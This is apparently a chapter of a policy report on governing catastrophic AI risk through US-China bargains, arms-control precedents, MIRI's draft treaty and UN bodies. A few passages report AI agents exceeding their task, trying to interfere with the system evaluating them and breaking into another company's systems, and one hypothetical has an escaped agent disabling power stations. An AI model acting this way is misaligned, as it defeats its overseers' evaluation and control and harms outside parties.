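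Such a bargain is attractive because it doesn't require the two governments to agree about privacy, censorship or how fast AI should develop. But it would be hard to verify, because most of the warning signs would appear inside companies. An American satellite can count Chinese missile silos, but it can't show how much of a Chinese laboratory's research is done by an AI model. Someone would have to look inside the laboratory, and the American government would have to believe their report.

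### What Washington and Moscow managed

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do now, but they still made rules together for decades. Each agreement depended on particular conditions.

The hotline came out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when one of Nikita Khrushchev's most important messages took about twelve hours to reach John F. Kennedy in readable form. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it opened that August, using teleprinters rather than telephones. It cost little, and neither side had to give up weapons or admit inspectors. In the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours, American and Soviet leaders used it to explain what their fleets in the Mediterranean were doing.

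The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed the same summer, banned only the nuclear tests that each side could detect from a distance. Nuclear explosions in the air, under water and in space leave traces that other countries can pick up. Underground tests were harder to identify because they could be mistaken for earthquakes. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets offered three, so the treaty did not ban underground tests.

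When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, they shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and the Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep them from West Germany. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which left it. Nearly every other country belongs.

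The superpowers could not agree to limit their own missiles until verification improved. Reconnaissance satellites made the agreements of 1972 possible, because each side could count the other's launchers without entering its territory. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce military spending, accepted much more intrusive checks. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 medium-range missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years.

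The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The truth came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed. AI poses a similar problem, because military and civilian work look much alike, as they do in biology, and governments have strong reasons to conceal accidents.

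The hotline, the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty are still in force, but every treaty that limited the size of the American and Russian arsenals has ended. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002. It left the one on medium-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it. New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year, expired on 5 February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, ended a summit with calls for fewer nuclear weapons, but set no limits. Still, the number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from roughly 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, and most of that reduction happened while the treaties were in force.

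### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI became a larger part of their talks each time. American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

US and Chinese delegations discussed safeguards for the most powerful AI models in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep such models from "non-state bad actors" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This is probably the easiest subject for the two countries to agree on, because neither gains if a model helps a terrorist group make a virus. On 19 May a Chinese spokesman said the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue about AI between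 their governments (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*).

In their accounts of the Beijing summit, the United States promoted deals while China promoted a doctrine. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that China also uses. Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that they meant different things by it.

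The Washington summit, from 23 to 25 September, produced more specific results. The two sides had already held an AI dialogue a few days earlier as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a continuing AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese wording side by side. The two are nearly identical, but the American version schedules the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese one "in November 2026". The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*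 (2026), though the Chinese statement calls it AI throughout.

Neither government has explained how the channel will work. Berkowitz says it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for an alert, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Wagman describes a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. The published terms do not make clear whether the American government would have to inform China of a similar incident.

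A channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI accidents could prevent a war. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese company and begins to disable American power stations. American officials might take this for an attack by the Chinese state and retaliate. Chinese officials could use the channel to explain promptly that the agent was out of control and to share technical details that would help to stop it. But this would only help if the company told its government quickly, the government admitted the accident, and the Americans believed the message.

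Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", AsiaOne reported. The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention military decisions. China may well accept Bessent's version, which is consistent with Xi's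 words and with the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it has not publicly committed to it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

| Subject | Who announced it | What is written down | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments | A sentence or two in each government's September statement | Whether meetings take place |
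| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | One sentence in each statement, without a definition of an incident | Whether the line works, but not whether a government has kept an incident quiet |
| Crisis communication between the armed forces | Both governments | China's statement that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible" | Nothing until they sign it |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent, for the United States | On the Chinese side, only Xi's general remark about human control | Nothing at present |

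The United States and China would struggle to verify that people are involved in each other's military decisions, even if both governments wanted to. A missile looks the same whether an officer or a program chose its target. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a program's recommendation is involved in the decision but has little control over it. A promise to keep people involved is still worth having, because it gives officers on both sides a reason to object to a fully automatic system, but neither country could safely rely on it for its defence.

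As of 5 December, the fourth meeting of the year was due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In September the Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two leaders "intend to attend" each other's summits. AsiaOne's report suggests that much of the agenda will be trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. A definition of an AI incident, or a named office on each side to receive alerts, would be a modest advance on the present commitments.

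### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a far stricter bargain. MIRI, a Californian organisation, considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. Under the researchers' draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of more capable general AI until that work could proceed safely. People could keep using existing models.

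The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the limit. Clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022, would have to be in facilities that inspectors could monitor. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

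Simple arithmetic explains why the threshold for clusters is so low. An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A thousand could do it in a month. Companies have bought millions of chips at least this powerful, and inspectors would have to account for nearly all of them, because a thousand would fit easily in an ordinary warehouse. But chips are easier to track than most things that matter in AI, because very few factories can make them and large clusters use a lot of electricity. In the verification model, tracking chips is meant to make *p* high before a cheat has got very far.

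The draft also bans research that would make dangerous training cheaper or harder to detect. The coalition would deny outsiders chips and chipmaking machines. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force.

The researchers accepted that their treaty would restrict scientists' freedom and delay benefits that more capable AI might bring. They thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that more efficient training methods could undermine it. They also acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it. A year later, both leaders speak of keeping AI under human control, but neither has accepted a limit on training, and American policy is still to stay ahead in AI.

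### Distrust

Distrust between the two governments is the most obvious objection to such a bargain. US agreements with the Soviet Union suggest that they wouldn't need to trust each other if they agreed only to things they could check. But both sides know that much of AI development is hard to check.

Unequal capabilities make distrust worse. China has long refused to limit its nuclear arsenal by treaty while the American one is several times larger, and a freeze on AI might similarly preserve an American lead. In May Bessent said that China was interested in safeguards because the United States was ahead. If he is right, China might lose interest once it caught up, just when the United States might become keener. The United States and the Soviet Union found limits easier to accept in 1972 because their nuclear arsenals had become roughly equal.

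The relationship also depends heavily on two men. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029. A treaty would be more likely to outlast his presidency than an informal understanding, but it would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, is more hopeful, telling the Associated Press that the new working-level and military contacts looked like an effort to make stability more durable (*China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Officials who meet regularly may keep a channel open when their leaders quarrel, as American and Soviet officials often did. But the United States tightened its chip controls only three days before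 the Shenzhen meeting, and disputes over technology are hard to separate from talks about its dangers.

### Countries without a vote

The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people, so a bargain between them would leave the rest without a say. Under the MIRI treaty, a country that had never agreed to the rules could be attacked for breaking them. That would fail Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of consent even if the treaty prevented extinction. Many governments don't share MIRI's view of the danger, and might suspect that the two leading AI powers were using the treaty to protect their lead.

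Other countries also have particular reasons to fear a bargain. According to Xinhua, Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", at the same meeting where Xi asked for cooperation on AI. There is no public evidence that one was offered in exchange for the other. But Taiwan's 23 million people would probably not welcome a system in which the two powers settled such questions between themselves.

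The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how two powers can win wider consent for unequal rules. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it, but other governments negotiated changes, chose whether to sign, and received something in return. China denounced the treaty as discriminatory and joined only in 1992. An AI agreement could offer other countries cheap access to safe models, a share in inspections, and a vote on when to lift the limits. Some countries could insist on such terms, because the coalition could not control the supply of chips without Taiwan and the Netherlands. Researchers have also drafted an agreement that middle powers could begin without waiting for the United States or China.

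### If more countries can build it

A bargain between the United States and China can address most of the risk only while few others can create it. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, but by 1964 five countries had tested one. AI may spread faster because copying a model doesn't require a material like uranium, and many Chinese models are already free to download.

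Suppose a dangerous system takes 10,000 chips to train today and better methods cut that number by two-thirds every year. After five years, about 41 chips would be enough. Thousands of companies and universities could afford them, so a pact between two governments would cover only a small part of the danger.

The agreement would also become less reliable as more parties had to keep it. If each capable actor independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding back for a decade, the chance that all of them do so is 90 per cent for two actors, 60 per cent for ten and 36 per cent for 20.

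MIRI's ban on research is meant to slow this spread, but it is the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a few people can work out a better training method on a whiteboard, without the large power supply that lets inspectors find a data centre. Both governments would have an interest in preventing such work, as the superpowers did in preventing new nuclear states. They would probably succeed for some years but not indefinitely, so they would need to use that time to bring in other countries or learn how to build such systems safely.

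## The United Nations and its agencies

The United Nations includes nearly every country that a bargain between the United States and China would leave out. All 193 member states have accepted its founding treaty, the Charter of 1945. Each has one vote in the General Assembly, but on most subjects the Assembly can only make recommendations. The Security Council has 15 members and can give legally binding orders to all 193. Agencies with their own treaties and budgets, such as WHO and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), do much of the practical work.

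### How the Security Council handles a threat

Suppose intelligence agencies learn that a militia in a small country is engineering a deadly virus, and that the country's government won't stop it. Any UN member or the Secretary-General can bring the matter to the Security Council. The Council has five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms.

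Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council decides whether a situation is a threat to the peace. The Charter doesn't define that phrase, so the Council can apply it to almost anything its members agree on. In September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the Council applied it to a disease outbreak for the first time.

Article 41 then allows the Council to order measures short of force, such as freezing the government's assets, banning trade and stopping flights. If these would be inadequate, Article 42 allows military action. The Charter's drafters expected governments to make troops available to the Council, but no government ever signed an agreement to do so. The Council instead authorises willing states to use their own forces, as it did in 1990 after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Article 25 obliges all UN members, including the 178 that have no vote on the Council, to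 carry out its decisions.

A Security Council decision needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, but not by abstaining. Elected members can also block a decision, but only if seven of them withhold their votes.

Game theorists measure this imbalance with the Shapley–Shubik index. They imagine that members come round to a proposal one at a time, in random order, and count how often each member's support is what makes it pass. An elected member is decisive only if it arrives ninth, after all five permanent members and three of the other nine elected ones. The share of possible orders in which this happens is

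C(9,3) × 8! × 6! ÷ 15! ≈ 0.0019

or about 0.2 per cent, where C(9,3) is the number of ways to choose three members from nine. Each permanent member is decisive in about 19.6 per cent of orders, roughly a hundred times as often. The index somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it treats a permanent member that abstains as if it had used its veto.

### The veto and the amendment rule

The Council might well act against the militia if no permanent member wanted to protect it. If the laboratory belonged to the Chinese or American government, that government would veto any sanctions. A country that is party to a dispute has to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it orders sanctions or force. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft resolution demanding that it withdraw. Eleven members voted for the resolution and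 three abstained.

Permanent members can also stop the Council from treating a threat as part of its remit. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have made climate change a regular part of the Council's work on security, although 12 members voted for the draft. In 2020 the Council did not pass its first resolution on COVID-19, a call for ceasefires, until July because the United States and China could not agree on whether to mention WHO.

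The drafters of the UN Charter included the veto because they wanted the strongest states to join and stay. The United States had never joined the UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, and Japan, Germany and Italy had left it. The drafters also thought it would be dangerous for the UN to vote itself into a war with a great power, an argument that is stronger now that all five permanent members have nuclear weapons. But the veto also means that the Security Council cannot restrain the advanced AI work of the two countries with most of the world's computing power unless they consent.

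Article 108 of the UN Charter makes the veto very hard to remove. Two-thirds of the General Assembly's members, or 129 states, must vote for an amendment, and two-thirds of members must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Members have enlarged the Council only once, from 11 seats to 15 in 1965. Britain and France hold permanent seats with less than 2 per cent of the world's people between them, while no country in Africa or Latin America has one. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan have campaigned together for permanent seats for two decades, but regional rivals such as Pakistan and Italy oppose them.

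When a veto blocks the Security Council, the General Assembly can hold an emergency session and recommend action. In March 2022, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. The resolution was not legally binding, and Russia ignored it.

### Resolutions 1373 and 1540

The Council can do a great deal when its permanent members agree. Before 2001 it had mostly given orders about particular countries and conflicts. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on the United States, it unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. The Council's 15 members had in effect legislated for every state in one evening, with no expiry date, and had taken much of the text from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified.

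Every UN member sent the Security Council a report on its counter-terrorism laws within about two years of resolution 1373. However, the resolution doesn't define terrorism, and some governments used it to justify laws against peaceful opponents.

Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004, bears more directly on existential threats. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had just confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad through a private network, and the existing weapons treaties dealt mainly with governments. The resolution requires every state to pass laws barring private groups from making or possessing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also track and guard dangerous materials and control their export.

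About 185 governments have filed at least one report on how they carry out resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted in 2004. The number of reports overstates the resolution's success, because a government can file one and still have few relevant laws, and a country with good laws may have no inspectors. The Council committee that reviews the reports has at most nine experts and can't punish anyone. Its reviews have found fewer controls on biological materials than on nuclear or chemical ones, which is worrying because a small group could more easily make a virus than a nuclear bomb. The Council has extended the committee's mandate until November 2032.

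The treaties do little to make up for this weakness. When Rhodes and Kemp mapped the institutions that deal with catastrophic risks, the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff and an annual budget of around €70 million, while the ban on biological weapons had a support unit of three people.

In 2004, India and several other countries objected that the 15-member Security Council had no right to legislate for every country. The permanent members had agreed easily because they were keeping weapons from other people and giving up none of their own. They might agree for the same reason to require every state to prevent terrorists from using AI to design a virus. Limiting their own most advanced AI would be a much greater sacrifice.

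### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, offered to put the technology under a world authority whose penalties no state could veto. The idea came from a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. Its scientific advisers included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

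The committee thought that inspections alone would fail. A national plant that enriched uranium for power stations could switch to making bomb material, and an inspector would have to work out what its owners intended. The committee therefore proposed that an international authority own or manage all uranium mines and every plant that could produce material for a bomb. Countries would keep only safe activities, such as medical research. Inspectors would not need to judge intentions, because any nationally controlled plant that could produce bomb material would be illegal.

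The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to a new UN commission on 14 June 1946. He had added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile once the system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls, and the veto would stay. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

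Each side's proposal required the other to take the greater risk during the transition. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb, which it was. Removing the veto also seemed to favour the United States, since most UN members in 1946 were friendly to it and would probably have voted with it. The Americans also tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the negotiations. Historians still disagree about whether either government seriously wanted an agreement.

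A world authority for AI would face a similar sequencing problem, because the country that was ahead when talks began would want to stay ahead until the controls worked. It would also start from a worse position in some respects, because in 1946 only one country had the atomic bomb, and that country was offering to give it up.

### What the IAEA can do

The countries that founded the IAEA in 1957, after a proposal by President Dwight Eisenhower, gave it much less power. It doesn't own the world's nuclear plants. Its inspectors count the nuclear material in countries that have agreed to inspections, install seals and cameras, and check that nothing is missing. They aim to notice the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly what a first bomb would require. They aim to notice the loss within a month if a government could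 quickly turn the material into a weapon.

At first, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked what governments declared, and Iraq hid a large nuclear weapons programme until its defeat in 1991. About 140 countries have since accepted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access.

The IAEA cannot punish a country that cheats. Its board of 35 governments can report the country to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. This worked for a time with Iran, which the board reported in 2006. Council sanctions from that December helped bring about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's enrichment of uranium, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018. In June 2025, the day after the board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States soon did the same. Iran then suspended cooperation,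 and inspectors lost track of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. The Security Council imposed sanctions after each of North Korea's first six nuclear tests. But by 2024 Russia was using North Korean shells in Ukraine, and that March it vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions.

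The IAEA, often suggested as a model for an AI agency, mainly inspects countries that don't have nuclear weapons. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which do have them, accept inspections only voluntarily. An AI agency would instead have to begin with the United States and China.

### Smallpox and COVID-19

The UN's greatest success against a global danger was the eradication of smallpox, led by the World Health Organization (WHO), an agency that couldn't compel anyone. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed the effort in 1958. WHO's members agreed the next year but provided little money. In 1966 they narrowly approved $2.4 million a year for an intensified campaign, which began in 1967 under Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist.

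The Soviet Union donated well over a billion doses of freeze-dried smallpox vaccine, which could survive tropical heat, and the United States provided money and many of the specialists. The teams soon found that they didn't have to vaccinate everyone. They could stop the virus from spreading by searching for cases, isolating the patients and vaccinating the people around them. WHO's members declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

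The intensified campaign cost about $300 million, including what poor countries spent themselves. By Barrett's estimate of the benefits, the world recovers that sum in less than three months. WHO could not force governments to cooperate, but some cooperating governments used force on their citizens. In parts of South Asia, vaccinators broke into homes at night and held people down to vaccinate them.

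COVID-19 was much harder to control, because people could spread it before they felt ill. WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. On 22 and 23 January its expert committee was divided over whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. WHO declared one on 30 January, when it knew of only 98 cases and no deaths outside China. This was the highest level of alert under the international rules, but it didn't oblige any government to prepare. Many waited until WHO used the word "pandemic" on 11 March, although the word had no legal force. An independent panel that WHO set up at its members' request later called February 2020 a lost month.

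Vaccine distribution also went wrong. WHO and its partners, including the vaccine alliance Gavi, set up a scheme called COVAX to buy doses for the whole world and share them out by population. They aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but COVAX did not deliver its billionth until 15 January 2022. At that point only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received any vaccine, while rich countries were giving third doses. The total reached nearly two billion by the time the scheme closed at the end of 2023.

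Rich governments had signed their own contracts with manufacturers while COVAX was still raising money. In March 2021 India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, held back exports to vaccinate its own people during a severe second wave. COVAX could not overrule any of these governments. Smallpox vaccine had been plentiful, and the superpowers protected themselves by sending it to poor countries, but in 2021 every dose sent abroad was one that a government could have given to its own voters. How quickly the rest of the world got vaccines depended on output as well as goodwill.

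### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 to avoid repeating these failures. The agreement doesn't bind anyone yet, though WHO describes it as legally binding. Governments can't sign it until they have agreed on an annex about sharing pathogens, and it will then need 60 ratifications.

The annex would set up a trade between countries where new diseases appear and countries that make vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Under the proposed system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In return, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to about 20 per cent of their vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic, and donate at least half of that share.

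After negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex, WHO's members gave them another year on 22 May 2026, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026). The African countries and the EU each proposed a model in July. Both models include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO and legally binding contracts with users of the data, but they differ on where to keep the samples and sequences, who may have them, and when a company's obligations begin. More than 80 states had already proposed draft contracts in December 2025. A major dispute is whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms, leaving WHO to negotiate the rest with each manufacturer.

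Even the definitions are contentious. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators were still discussing which microbes count as having "pandemic potential" and whether to exclude influenza. Delegates from rich and poor countries said that the mood was calm and their positions were converging. After another round in November, member states repeated their aim of finishing in time for the May 2027 assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May*, 2026).

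The United States has left WHO, so it is not part of the agreement. An American manufacturer could still sign a contract, because the contracts would be with companies, though the US government might object. The agreement expressly denies WHO any authority to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations. If it had been in force in 2020, it might have got vaccines to poor countries sooner, but it would not have let WHO send investigators to Wuhan without China's permission.

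### AI at the UN in 2026

The UN's work on AI consists almost entirely of advice and discussion. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 members, chosen from all regions, and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first meeting, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, as the first international forum on AI to seat all 193 UN member states. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

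The panel's first report warned that by the time evidence about AI's dangers is clear, it may be too late to act on it. It found that the length of software tasks that AI agents could do was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged. Its chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This may make the panel easier for rival governments to trust, but it leaves them to decide what, if anything, to do about its warnings.

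In more than 1,500 written submissions sent before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked building their own AI skills and resources first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A world body that faithfully represented governments might therefore not make preventing extinction its priority.

The proposal from Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to connect the many existing AI initiatives. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests this could give countries common terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports, but could not bind the United States or China. That week, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", and Tomas Lamanauskas of the ITU thought binding global rules were out of reach in the current political climate, according to Stokel-Walker.

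Over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. The scientific panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September, warning that safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The brief described a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm, according to Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. The panel produced the brief within weeks, which is quick for an international scientific body.

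On the same day, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The signatories included Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but none of the Council's permanent members was on the original list. Such an institution could call an emergency meeting about a dangerous model, but the leaders did not propose empowering it to stop the model.

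The week before his last address to the General Assembly, Guterres named runaway AI, climate change and inequality as existential threats (Global Issues, *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly*, 2026). In the address, on 22 September, he asked the leading AI countries to share information on risks and cooperate on testing (Slodkowski, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars in*, Reuters, 2026). Trump spoke soon afterwards and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

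The next day France brought the subject to the Security Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council that AI could threaten humanity's survival or its control of its future. Altman said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, and to set common standards for testing.

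A binding resolution is unlikely soon because the permanent members disagree about how to govern AI. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Britain wanted a single set of global standards and promised to pursue them when it leads the G20 in 2027. France compared AI to the atom and called for international regulation. Michael Kratsios, for the United States, opposed constraining AI with any new global structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against exclusive technological blocs and promoted open-source models.

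Even a non-binding resolution can now divide the Assembly. In March 2024 it adopted an American resolution on safe AI without a vote. In November 2026 one of its committees approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the EU objected (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Russia wrote the draft and left out military AI, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft supports the scientific panel and the Dialogue, the legal news agency RAPSI reports, so much of the disagreement was probably about who proposed it. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

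### Which decisions bind

UN bodies differ greatly in what they can require of a government, and the ones that deal specifically with AI can require nothing.

| Body | What it can decide | Whom the decision binds | How a state can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Sanctions, force, general rules such as resolution 1540 | All members | A permanent member can veto it |
| General Assembly | Recommendations, and the UN's budget | All members, on the budget only | Ignore a recommendation, or pay late |
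| WHO's assembly | Health regulations and treaties | Members that don't opt out of a regulation, and states that ratify a treaty | Opt out, don't ratify, or leave WHO |
| IAEA | Inspections and findings of non-compliance | States that have accepted inspections | Refuse access and hope for a veto in the Council |
| Scientific panel on AI | Reports | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Global Dialogue on AI | Summaries of discussion | Nobody | Not applicable |

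Advice can still help governments that want to act but lack information. The asteroid warning groups that the General Assembly endorsed provide this kind of advice, and scientific assessments helped lead to the treaty that protects the ozone layer. But advice is unlikely to be enough when a government gains by ignoring it. Binding rules can also fail if nobody enforces them, as with many of the duties in resolution 1540.

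### Membership and money

Because nearly every state is a member, the UN has a better claim to speak for the world than any single state. Rival governments already have ambassadors there, and a country can accept an inspector or vaccinator from a UN agency more easily than one from the United States or China. The smallpox campaign depended on this acceptance during the Cold War. But in an emergency, equality among member states would matter most in the Security Council, where only the five permanent members have a veto.

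The UN is also short of money. Members cut its regular budget by about 7 per cent, from $3.72 billion in 2025 to $3.45 billion in 2026, and eliminated some 2,900 posts. By SIPRI's figures for 2025, the world's armed forces spend $3.45 billion in less than 11 hours. Agencies such as WHO, and most peacekeeping, have separate budgets. WHO's is $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027 together, and donors decide how WHO may spend much of that money.

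Late payment does more harm than the cuts, because the UN can't borrow to cover a shortfall. Members still owed a record $1.57 billion to the regular budget at the end of 2025, and in January 2026 Guterres warned that the UN could run out of cash by July. At the start of February the United States owed $2.19 billion, more than 95 per cent of all unpaid contributions, including its bill for the new year. It paid about $160 million later that month. The United States and China are together responsible for 42 per cent of the regular budget, so either can cause a crisis by paying late.

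Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a country can lose its vote in the General Assembly if its unpaid dues equal or exceed its contributions for the previous two years. A permanent member of the Security Council would keep its veto there.

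## The European Union and other regional blocs

The European Union can pass most of its laws over the objections of several member states, and those laws bind companies as well as governments. Many foreign companies also follow EU rules in countries where the EU has no authority. The EU could therefore influence how the world handles a common danger even if no other government cooperated. It is also the leading example of states pooling sovereignty, which means letting a common body make decisions that bind them all.

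### How the EU exports its rules

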